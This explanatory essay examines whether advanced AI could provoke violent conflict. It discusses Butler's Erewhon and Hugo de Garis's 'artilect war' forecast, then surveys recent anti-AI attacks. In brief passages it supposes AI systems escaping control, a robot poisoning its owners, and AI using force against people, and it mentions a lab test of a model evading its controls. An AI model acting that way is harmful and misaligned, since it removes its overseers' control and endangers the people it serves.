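# Could advanced AI lead to violent conflict, and why would societies not simply remove it?

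## What would a conflict over advanced AI be about, and who would be on each side?

Some writers expect a violent conflict over whether to build machines far more intelligent than any person. No such machines exist yet, and most disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems that do: the jobs they replace, the data they learn from, and their use in policing. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher and the best known of these writers, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2001) that people who want such machines would fight a war late this century against people determined to prevent them, with perhaps billions dead.

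People often argue that societies could simply switch the machines off. Others doubt this because they expect that too much of daily life would depend on them by then.

This section is about conflicts over AI itself, in which people fight about whether to build it or keep it. A war over territory in which an army uses AI to choose targets is still a war over territory.

### The machines in question

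Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, and proposes testing for it with the cognitive tests psychologists already give people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025). Bostrom also allows for machines that are superintelligent in only one domain, as chess programs arguably are already, but people would not go to war over such narrow systems.

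Experts disagree about both lines. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a yardstick, on the ground that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way. This disagreement matters for a ban, which has to name a line that nobody may cross. If experts draw that line in different places, one side can believe that the other has crossed it while the other sincerely denies it.

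AI in late 2026 can already do some things that very few people can. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and a search that found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted repairs for them. People also use AI widely in offices, schools and homes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task is falling at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They still treat human-level AGI as a future milestone, which may be reached within a decade or later.

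### Butler's war on the machines

The idea that people might fight over advanced machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who later became a novelist, under the name "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution, then less than four years in print, to machinery. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than any animal had ever changed, and that people were improving them daily. He wrote that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. The machines would rule, but they would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them and to build new ones. To prevent this, Butler called for "war to the death" against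 machines and the destruction of every one of them.

The letter is at least half a joke. In a footnote, Butler solemnly identifies a rudimentary organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe. But he kept working on the idea, and in a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about an imaginary country, he recalled that he had written the letter before any other part of the book.

The novel's narrator finds a people who live roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century, yet keep a museum full of broken steam engines and clocks. Officials take away his watch. He learns that some centuries earlier a scholar had written a treatise to prove that machines would one day supplant the human race. Convinced by it, the people got rid of all machinery that had been in use for 271 years or less, a cut-off they settled on after a series of compromises, and made further invention a crime.

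The change caused deep misery, and a reaction against it very nearly succeeded. Machinists and anti-machinists fought a civil war for many years, which is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won. They wiped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics. But during the war they had used every known improvement in weaponry, and the fighting led to several new weapons.

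Butler's *Erewhon* gives a more careful picture than "people against machines", though a satire is not evidence of how real societies behave. People fight on both sides of its war. Removing the machines does not prevent the war, because those who want them back fight for them. The party that hates machines finds that it needs them to fight. Butler's scholar also describes, with disgust, people who expect no fight at all. They think the change will come too gradually to shock anyone, and that most people will accept the rule of machines in return for better and cheaper food and clothing.

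### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis ran a group in Kyoto that tried to make artificial brains, and later worked in Utah and China. His first paper on conflict over advanced AI, *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), appeared in the summer 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*. It forecast that the politics of the next century would center on who or what was to be the dominant species on the planet, and it called for a world conference to discuss the matter.

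De Garis called the machine in question an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", a word he apparently coined, according to World Wide Words, a website about English usage. He meant a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. The usual word for this idea is now "superintelligence", though most people mean a good deal less by it. In an early essay, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) added that a very clever machine that always obeyed people would not count. He was worried about machines that redesign themselves, because after enough redesigning nobody could predict how they would regard human beings.

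The same essay divides humanity into two camps, and his later work adds a third:

- **Cosmists** want artilects built. In de Garis's account they hold this almost as a religion, and regard a halt at the human level as a "cosmic tragedy".
- **Terrans** (the 1990 essay has "Terras") would stop them. An artilect might one day decide that people are pests, and the only way to bring that risk to zero is never to build one.
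- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects themselves, by adding machine parts to their own brains.

In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis reports the Cyborgs' argument that the conflict could be avoided if everyone became an artilect, since there would be no one left to threaten. He expects this argument to fail because, to a Terran, an advanced Cyborg is as alien and dangerous as an artilect. The one serious reply to the scholar's treatise in Butler's novel is similar to the Cyborgs' argument, holding that machines are merely limbs that people keep outside their bodies.

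Cosmists and Terrans disagree about a risk that nobody can measure and about who may impose it on whom. If artilects turned on humanity, they would not spare the people who had voted against building them. The Terrans in the 2008 paper call the Cosmists supremely selfish for this reason. A Cosmist can answer that a permanent ban would also bind everyone, including people not yet born.

Neither camp exists today as an organised party, and the labels don't fit real people well. De Garis thought nearly everyone was partly on both sides. He called himself a Cosmist, though not a complete one, because the prospect of the war appalled him. He also saw that much of the push towards artilects would come from people with no cosmic ambitions, which he called "creeping Cosmism". Companies, armies and government offices each want slightly smarter computers for their next task, and together these demands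 create a race that is very hard to slow.

The nearest thing to a Terran programme at present is a lawful appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It has 71,390 signatures. When it had a little over 50,000, the AI Safety Newsletter reported that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from both the left and the right, so the two sides do not match the usual political ones. A strict Terran would find the statement too weak, since it would allow building to begin once its conditions were met. On the other side, the statement's preamble says that many leading AI companies have the declared goal of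 building superintelligence in the coming decade. In de Garis's terms, that goal puts their staff among the Cosmists, even if they do not worship anything.

### Four levels of conflict

"War over AI" can mean anything from vandalism to human extinction. The possibilities fall into four levels, defined by who fights whom rather than by how many people die.

1. **Sabotage and attacks on individuals.** One person or a small group attacks the people who build or host AI, or their homes, offices and equipment.
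2. **Organised rebellion or civil war.** Armed movements inside a country fight its government, or each other, over whether AI should go ahead.
3. **War between states.** One government attacks another to stop it from building superintelligence, or from getting there first.
4. **War between people and AI systems.** AI systems use force against people on their own account, or people have to use force to get back control of them.

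Petitions, strikes, lawsuits and marches are on none of these levels, however angry they are.

The civil war in *Erewhon* belongs to the second level. Butler's 1863 letter sounds like the fourth, but machines then could not have fought back, and any resistance would have come from their owners. De Garis himself drew the most important of these distinctions, between an "artilect war", in which two groups of humans fight over whether to build the machines, and a "species dominance war", in which humans fight the machines once they are built. He thought either could happen without the other. If machines went from the first signs of real intelligence to runaway growth in less than about five years, people would probably have no time to form camps and fight each other, though a war with the machines might still follow.

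Evidence for one kind of conflict is at best weak evidence for another, because each depends on different conditions. One person with fuel and a few hours can set fire to a data centre. A rebellion needs recruits, money, weapons and somewhere to hide, and it rarely gets far unless part of the police or army stands aside. A war between states needs at least one government that prefers fighting to any deal on offer, and it could begin without any earlier sabotage or rebellion. A war between people and AI systems depends on whether AI can act against people without human orders and keep going when they try to stop it, which is largely a technical matter. A long list of arson attacks over AI would therefore be weak evidence that thousands of people would take up arms together, and hardly any evidence about what the United States or China would do. Likewise, a laboratory test in which an AI model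 evades its controls has no direct bearing on whether opponents of AI will start shooting.

The 2008 paper combines several of these levels in one story, which moves from heated debate through assassinations and burning factories to a coup and then a world war. Events could take that course, but each step needs its own reasons, and accepting that there would be heated debate doesn't commit a reader to accepting that there would be a world war.

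### Why not remove the machines?

All of these conflicts are destructive, and they would be pointless if the people who fear the machines could get rid of them in a less destructive way. At the end of the 1863 letter, Butler demands the destruction of every machine, then imagines a reader objecting that this is impossible. He answers that, if so, the harm is already done and "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

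The treatise in the novel uses steam to explain how such a thing could come about. The population had grown because of steam power, so taking it away would not return people to their earlier way of life. Its sudden loss would be like doubling the population without increasing the food supply, and in Butler's account the country would face general collapse. Steam in that passage is an embedded technology, meaning that other systems and daily routines depend on it and are disrupted if it is removed. A chess program is not embedded in this way, since a household that gives it up loses only a pastime.

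It is unclear whether AI is more like the chess program or steam, and the answer may vary by use. It also depends on who controls the machines and could turn them off. Why would a society not simply remove machines that seem dangerous?

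## Why did Hugo de Garis expect a war that kills billions, and does his argument hold?

De Garis thought that by the time machines were clever enough to frighten people, the world economy would depend on them and governments would want them as weapons, so people would not simply get rid of them. This is one step in a longer argument that ends in a world war. The outline already appears in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney's (1997) summary of an interview de Garis gave to *Wired*. He was still giving the same warning after he left university work, in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation describes.

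### Seven steps to a world war

The 2001 book text and the 2008 paper differ in their plots but share the same steps:

1. **Machines become more intelligent every year.** De Garis expected computers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held device could then process some 10⁴⁰ bits a second, against 10¹⁶ for a human brain (100 billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, and ten bits a second per connection). He granted that speed is not intelligence, and expected brain science to supply the rest.
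2. **Money and armies keep the process going.** Household robots, teaching machines and computers that hold conversations become the basis of the world economy, and millions of people earn their living from them. The United States and China keep building because neither can let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons.
3. **People divide over the risk of extinction.** Owners notice that each new model is cleverer than the last, and start to ask where this will stop.
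4. **The dispute turns violent.** Extremists murder the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories.
5. **The Terrans have to strike before artilects exist.** People stand some chance in a war against other people, and none in a war against artilects.
6. **The Cosmists see the attack coming and arm themselves.**
7. **The weapons of the late 21st century kill billions.** De Garis called this "gigadeath".

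In the 2001 version, de Garis has a machine do something terrible between the fourth step and the fifth. A household robot might poison its owners, or military robots might escape control. The public demands a ban, and in time nearly every country adopts one. A few hundred Cosmists then set up a secret colony in the asteroid belt, posing as a mining company or a religious order. There they build artilects and a weapon to deter an attack from Earth, such as a microscopic plague that destroys human brains, but the Terrans eventually find out.

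In de Garis's 2008 paper, the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million, and the Cosmists hit back at once. This plot does not require the Cosmists to leave the planet. De Garis did not think the choice of plot mattered much, since he expected most of the stories people could invent to end the same way. But he gives no third plot for readers who find both of his unlikely.

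De Garis called the war "almost certain" in 2001, which is a high level of confidence for a prediction that depends on seven steps. If each step had an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be about 20%. To reach 90%, each step would need a chance of nearly 99%.

### Why anyone would fight

Cosmists start by pointing out that a human life lasts about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, and the most fanatical of them in the book hold that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people. De Garis makes this more persuasive with a story. A visitor with godlike powers comes to Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals, Einstein and Beethoven's Ninth will never exist. The bacteria benefit, since the creatures that would have evolved would have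 eaten them in vast numbers. If this still seems a tragedy, they argue, then people who forbid artilects are committing one of the same kind, and humans are not intelligent enough to understand what they are preventing.

De Garis expected the Cosmists' near-religious devotion to produce the fanaticism that religions have produced. But the story of the bacteria only supports building artilects eventually. A Cosmist who thinks in billions of years loses almost nothing by waiting a century or two while people learn to do it safely. He would have reason to fight only if he expected a ban to be permanent.

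The Terran argument that de Garis thought hardest to refute came from his own research. He made artificial neural circuits by what he called evolutionary engineering, in which a program randomly changes a circuit, tests the results, keeps the best and repeats. This method can produce circuits that work well but that nobody understands, including the person who made them. If artilects have to be made this way, no one can tell from their structure how they will treat people, and any figure a Cosmist offers for the risk is a guess. Testing an artilect in the factory doesn't solve the problem, because it might escape during the test, and neither does building it in deep space, because it could come back.

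Developers now train AI systems differently, by adjusting billions of numbers little by little to reduce errors, but much of the difficulty remains because nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. This part of the Terran case still holds. De Garis's Terrans have a weaker argument for killing a few million Cosmists, which they compare to shooting a burglar who has started to murder one's family. A court would ask whether the danger was immediate and whether some lesser measure would have stopped it. Terrans who controlled the police, the customs service and the electricity supply would have many lesser measures to try.

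### Readers and colleagues who expected peace

De Garis printed letters from people who thought he was exaggerating. One wrote that humans evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them, and proposed giving artilects the same respect as any human. De Garis replied that this depended on trust, and that Terran leaders could not rely on trust when the survival of the species was at stake. They would hope for the best and plan for a war against the Cosmists. He answered the point about respect by saying that people feel so superior to cows and pigs that they butcher them without caring.

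A man who had heard de Garis speak in Melbourne expected artilects to become part of human life gradually, until people no longer thought a human body was important to being human. De Garis answered that some people would welcome this and others never would, and that most mothers would recoil from modifying their babies. He foresaw "distrust, hatred, and in the longer term, war". Other readers proposed a kill switch, but he thought it would be impractical to shut down a network that people depended on for their livelihoods.

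His reply about trust is good but incomplete. People could go to war over artilects even if the artilects would in fact be kind, as long as enough people with weapons fear that they might not be. But people who fear a technology usually begin with rules, inspections and bans. These nearly work in the 2001 plot, where almost the whole world ends up with a ban and the war depends on a few hundred people in the asteroid belt.

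Several of his colleagues were also more hopeful. The roboticist Hans Moravec likewise imagined the builders of intelligent machines leaving the Earth, but, as Finney noted, he expected some stability to follow because the machines would leave the planet alone for a time. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who edited a journal issue on artificial brains with de Garis, did not share his pessimism. Ray Kurzweil, who is well known for his predictions about machine intelligence and debated de Garis in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, did not share it either.

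Kurzweil's optimism amounts to the Cyborg position. As Geraci (2010) explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Kurzweil expects people to copy their minds into machines and live on there. De Garis answered that this would prevent a war only if everyone changed at the same rate, which he said would not happen. He is surely right about the rate, but he simply assumes that the people who hold back would take up arms.

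### Eight ways out

Near the end of the book, de Garis lists eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe and asks readers to send him a better one so that he can sleep at night.

| Way out | Why de Garis doubted it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Terrans quickly kill all the Cosmists, a few million people, before they can organise. | Cosmists will see the issue first. After that the two camps will grow in roughly equal numbers, and both will have time to prepare. |
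| 2. Artilects arise so gradually that people get used to them, and then they leave the planet. | This is plausible, but Terran leaders would never accept the risk that the artilects might turn on people. |
| 3. Early experiments go so badly that Cosmism dies out. | Die-hards would carry on, and a few hundred of them would be enough. |
| 4. Becoming a Cyborg proves so attractive that no Terrans are left. | This is harder to judge, but millions would refuse, and rich countries would change faster than poor ones. |
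| 5. Cosmists escape into deep space and die there. | They would plan too carefully for that, and the Terrans would hunt them down. |
| 6. Cosmists escape and build artilects, which leave the solar system. | This might really happen, but billions of Terrans would probably invent a missile fast enough to catch the ship. |
| 7. Cosmists escape and build artilects, which die out or kill each other. | Terrans would not stake human survival on it. |
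| 8. Cosmists escape and build artilects, which older and greater artilects from elsewhere destroy. | Older artilects would be more likely to help the new ones than to help people. |

The answers are inconsistent. De Garis rejects a quick Terran victory because he expects the two camps to be about equal in size, but he rejects a Cosmist escape because he expects the Terrans to outnumber the Cosmists so heavily that they can out-invent them. In his chapter on the war he takes the second view, saying that most people will turn Terran when they have to choose. But a large Terran majority makes a quick Terran victory much more likely than he allows.

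The list also leaves out the most obvious possibilities, such as a treaty, inspection of computer factories, or a long delay that both camps dislike but can tolerate. The only Terran victory on it begins with the killing of several million people. Some of the objections repeat the fifth step of the argument. The claim that Terran leaders would never accept a gradual and harmless rise of artilects assumes that they would prefer a war in which billions die.

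De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, wrote that he saw no way out because the logic was "so relentless". He even suggested that the laws of physics might make the rise of the artilect inevitable. Geraci, a scholar of religion, explains this sense of inevitability differently. He counts de Garis among popular writers on AI whose forecasts closely resemble ancient Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. In both, the present world is frustrating, a great change is coming that nobody can prevent, and a higher kind of existence follows it.

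The resemblance is a reason to examine every claim of inevitability closely, though it doesn't show that the forecast is false, and Geraci doesn't claim that it does. His comparison with Japan weakens one of these claims. De Garis argued that people have an evolved fear of anything different, and that this would turn them against clever machines. Geraci reports that Japanese factories bringing in their first industrial robots often had Shinto priests perform a ritual, and that workers gave the machines flowers. If people have such a fear, their culture can do a lot to calm it.

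### Are the machines on schedule?

Some critics attacked the first step. *Why robots won't rule the world* (Malcolm, 2000) collects arguments against the idea that intelligent machines will replace people as the dominant form of life. Malcolm was surprised that educated people took the idea seriously, and he dismissed de Garis's predictions as "entertaining science fiction horror stories", as quoted in Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*. According to the same article, de Garis later published antisemitic conspiracy writings, but this argument does not depend on them.

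AI now produces mathematical proofs and repairs software, so Malcolm's criticism is not fatal to de Garis's argument. It would be if machines had stayed as they were in 2000, since nobody would fight over them. De Garis expected computers to store a bit on each atom by 2020, which did not happen, but progress on intelligence came sooner than he expected. He thought it would take at least 50 years, until about 2051, even to begin making real progress on artificial brains. Developers have already got a long way towards his conversational computers without first working out how the human brain operates. The second step of his argument has held up well too, since companies and governments are racing to build more capable systems, and the two leading countries are the ones he named.

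This speed is a problem for the rest of his argument, because the war he predicts would need time to develop. He told Bayley, who interviewed him for Vice, that he rejected the idea of a war of humans against machines because people would become alarmed before the machines became really smart. In the book, de Garis allowed the public five to ten years to react to the first signs of real intelligence. If those signs were the chatbots that millions of people began using in late 2022, his five-year minimum ends in late 2027. A take-off soon after that would give Cosmists and Terrans little time to form parties, let alone build arsenals. A slower take-off would leave enough time for the events he predicted, but they would happen several decades earlier than he expected.

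Kevin Warwick, a British robotics researcher, objected on different grounds, calling the forecast a "hellish nightmare", according to Knowledge (XXG). But he did not think the machines were harmless. Bishop, a former colleague, recalls that Warwick had made a very similar prediction in a 1997 book, that machines would overtake and replace people.

In 2000, de Garis asked Warwick which side he was on. Warwick said he was against building artilects, and de Garis felt a shiver go up his spine. It reminded him of the early debates among Russian revolutionaries, which began as an intellectual difference and ended in civil war. Geraci notes that Warwick also believes all human beings will become cyborgs. De Garis's Terrans would want to kill him for that belief, even though he shares their opposition to building artilects.

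### Three wars and a line

De Garis gets the figure of billions from a graph in the 2008 paper. He plots 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then extends the trend to the late 21st century.

The projected death toll depends heavily on how one extends the trend. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, the middle of his range, and deaths grow by a constant percentage, they double about every 21 years between 1815 and 1945 and reach roughly 9 billion by 2090. A Second World War toll of 50 million gives about 4 billion instead, and 100 million gives about 17 billion, far more people than anyone expects to be alive. A straight line through the 1815 and 1945 figures reaches only about 160 million. Doubling every 21 years would also put a major war in 2026 at around a billion deaths, whereas the deadliest wars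 since 1945 have killed a few million people each.

De Garis's choice of wars makes the rise in death tolls look steadier than it was. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. The Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that ended in 1864, killed perhaps 20 to 30 million, as many as the First World War, although it was fought half a century earlier and mostly with simpler weapons. In his 2001 essay, de Garis bases his prediction of billions of deaths on a different figure, the 200 million people who died for political reasons in the 20th century. That total includes purges and genocides, so it is weak evidence for the size of any single war.

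Researchers who study the whole record of wars do not find his trend. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, showed in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960) that small wars are common and huge ones rare, in a fairly regular proportion, and that wars break out at irregular intervals, much as accidents do. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found no firm evidence that they were becoming larger or smaller. In his model, a war ten times as deadly as another is roughly a third as likely. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied two thousand years of conflicts and found no trend in the timing of the largest ones either.

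A war with billions of deaths is still possible. Cirillo and Taleb warn that past averages understate the danger, because a single enormous war can outweigh all the others. In Clauset's model, the typical wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years, with very wide uncertainty. That implies a chance of around 4% between now and 2100. This figure covers wars over any issue and is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past two centuries.

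De Garis would reply that new weapons break the pattern, and he can support this without his graph. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. A war on the scale he feared is therefore possible with existing weapons. But the number of people a war could kill is not evidence that a dispute over AI would cause one.

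### From a show of hands to two armies

De Garis's evidence for an even split is a vote he used to hold at the end of his talks. He asked whether humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines" even though they might wipe people out. He reports that the result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60, which surprised him because he had at first expected about 10% Cosmists and 90% Terrans.

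People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are not representative of the public, and these audiences had just listened for an hour to de Garis, who was enthusiastic about the prospect. His first guess seems more accurate. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, which may have influenced its choice of question. But the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign, also found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only one in ten were more excited than concerned.

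The surveys don't measure quite what de Garis asked, because they cover only Americans and because someone who wants to wait for proof of safety is not a strict Terran. Still, they suggest a large, cautious majority facing a small group of enthusiasts, some of them very rich, rather than two camps of equal size. Such a majority can win elections and pass laws, so it doesn't need the coup in the 2008 paper. A government might ignore that majority and keep building in secret, as de Garis expected the American and Chinese governments to do, but then the world's two strongest armies would both be on the Cosmist side.

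Even if opinion really were split fifty-fifty, that would be weak evidence of a coming war. Americans have argued bitterly about abortion for half a century, and many on each side believe that lives or basic freedoms are at stake, but they have not gone to war over it. And if nearly everyone is partly on both sides, as de Garis thought, a yes-or-no vote sorts people into two blocs and hides the doubts that make them less likely to fight.

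De Garis compared the struggle he expected to the one between capitalism and communism. Millions of people did die in revolutions, purges and civil wars over that dispute, largely where one side controlled a state or had its own army. But the two strongest powers, each able to destroy the other, never fought each other directly. De Garis expected a similar balance of terror between the Earth and the asteroid colony, and gave no good reason why it would fail.

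The fifth step has another problem. The Terrans strike first because they expect to lose their chance if they wait, a motive with a long history in wars between states. But de Garis also believed that if the Cosmists were killed, new groups would form in secret and try again, through several rounds of war, until they eventually won. A Terran who accepted this would know that a first strike could kill billions of people and delay the Cosmists' victory by only a few decades.

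The fourth step requires much less, because sabotage and assassination do not need a majority, a government or an army. De Garis also did not expect them to lead straight to war. In his account, the public keeps grudgingly accepting smarter machines despite occasional attacks on companies and the murder of their chiefs, as long as the machines themselves hurt nobody.

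## What violence over AI has there been so far?

De Garis expected extremists to murder the heads of AI companies well before any war. By December 2026, prosecutors in California had accused one man of attempting such a murder. Other people had shot at a city councilman's home and smashed the windows of an AI institute, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with machines far more intelligent than humans. There are no reports of deaths from any of these attacks.

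All of this belongs to the lowest of the four levels of conflict, sabotage and attacks on individuals. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes military attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, but these were part of wars between states.

### Attacks on people

Early on 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman was not hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors allege that he also told security guards at OpenAI's headquarters that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a list of names and addresses of AI executives. Investigators also reported finding online writings in which he warned that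 the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. In July his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it then. On 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

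Police also considered whether he had help. In June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). That call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Fear of extinction may not be the whole motive. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, writes in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that Moreno-Gama reportedly took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Months before the attack, Moreno-Gama had reportedly talked in a podcast interview of doing the same to other chief executives. The UnitedHealthcare killing was not about AI, so if these reports are right, hostility to chief executives in general may have mattered as much as fear of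 extinction. If the defence is right, illness may have mattered more than either.

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman, and left a note under the doormat that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported plans for a data centre in his district. Nothing in the note suggests that the writer was afraid of superintelligence. As of that spring, no court had ruled on who was responsible.

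Threats are harder to count than attacks. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group committed to non-violence. Local officials and developers have also received threats. ValueTheMarkets' *Understanding the Emergence of Anti-Tech Violent Extremism Related to AI* cites research by the Soufan Center, a New York organisation that studies security threats, which found a marked rise in violent talk about AI's supporters, data centre developers and policymakers between late 2025 and May 2026. In a briefing that May, The Soufan Center (2026) warned that anger over data centres could lead to violence against election candidates who support them. Very few people who post threats act on them, so a rise in violent talk is weak evidence that attacks will follow. But a councillor who receives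 a threat usually cannot tell whether the sender means it.

### Attacks on buildings and power supplies

By September 2025 there had been only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure, according to *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE. RANE expected the violence to get worse because it thought AI would feed existing extremist ideologies and create new ones.

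That same month, crowds in Nepal burned a data centre and government buildings during protests against corruption and a government ban on social media platforms. AI was not the motive. A list of burned data centres would include this one, so it would be a poor measure of anger at AI.

The clearest attack on an AI building came a year later in Montreal. About ten people smashed the windows of an office building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute, and sprayed graffiti on its walls, including "burn the data centers". Vandals also damaged an AI company's building nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) suggests in its headline that protesters wrecked the inside of a laboratory, but the police statement in the article mentions only broken windows and graffiti. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene, then released her without conditions.

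In Europe, saboteurs have attacked power supplies, and AI is at most one of their complaints. Early in 2026, a German group called Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") cut off power to thousands of people in Berlin, according to Lubrano. The same group had sabotaged a Tesla factory in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* attributes the Tesla attack to the group's opposition to Elon Musk, whom the group called a "techno-fascist". On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France, and nearby arms factories lost power. The choice of target suggests the cell opposed weapons at least as much as computers.

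On 3 April 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing acts of terrorism. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) describes him as an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to abolish industrial civilisation. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, on which he allegedly encouraged attacks on major institutions. He was allegedly inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1996 in a one-man campaign against modern technology.

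### How much violence is this?

Nobody knows how many such attacks there have been worldwide. Lubrano notes that there is not yet a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases put many of them in the wrong category. Even Kaczynski often appears as an environmentalist. Any total would also be much larger if it included every attack on the power grid by people who hate modern technology, rather than only attacks on people and buildings connected with AI.

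ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 39 extremist or grievance-based attacks and 35 foiled plots in the United States in 2025, across all motives. The attacks killed 50 people. The known violence over AI is small by comparison, but one person could change that. Kaczynski killed three people on his own, long before AI was a public issue.

Lubrano sees the April 2026 attacks as a step in a "quiet escalation" of anti-technology violence in recent years. He may well be right, but he relies on individual cases because no count exists. He also observes that most anti-technology attacks go unnoticed, whereas the attack on Altman's home drew unusual attention to the subject. Once journalists become interested in a kind of crime, they will find more of it even if the number of crimes stays the same. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source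 of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the record of anti-AI violence alongside how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

### Extinction and electricity bills

Anti-technology extremism means supporting or using violence against technology and the people who make or host it. Lubrano divides the grievances behind it into three kinds:

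- **Material** grievances concern people's livelihoods. Technology takes their jobs, exploits them or widens the gap between rich and poor.
- **Ontological** grievances concern what it is to be human. People feel that life among machines has lost its meaning, or that they no longer control it.
- **Existential** grievances concern survival. People believe that technology threatens humanity, nature or civilisation itself.

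Lubrano thinks AI has become such a prominent target because it can provoke all three and because it has come to stand for technological change as a whole. Many of the extremists he studies see technology as a single "mega-machine" in which every part supports the rest, so they have reason to attack whichever part seems most important at the time.

The writings that investigators attribute to Moreno-Gama express an existential grievance that a Terran would recognise. Most opposition to data centres is material. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups in 42 US states were opposing them, according to the Soufan Center, which quotes figures from the research firm Data Center Watch. These groups complain of polluted water, higher electricity bills, constant noise and how few jobs the buildings bring. People in some towns have started campaigning before anyone has proposed a data centre there,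 after reading about what happened elsewhere. In February 2026, residents in Malaysia held the country's first protest at a data centre construction site.

A council can satisfy most local opponents of a data centre by refusing a permit, making the operator pay for new power lines or moving the building away from houses. These measures would not satisfy someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because a data centre in the next state would be just as dangerous to him. People with this fear are not necessarily more violent, and many of them have taken the peaceful step of signing the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence.

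A survey of American adults found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence, according to *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. This association does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions in general may be more likely to express both. People who say in surveys that violence is justified also very rarely commit any.

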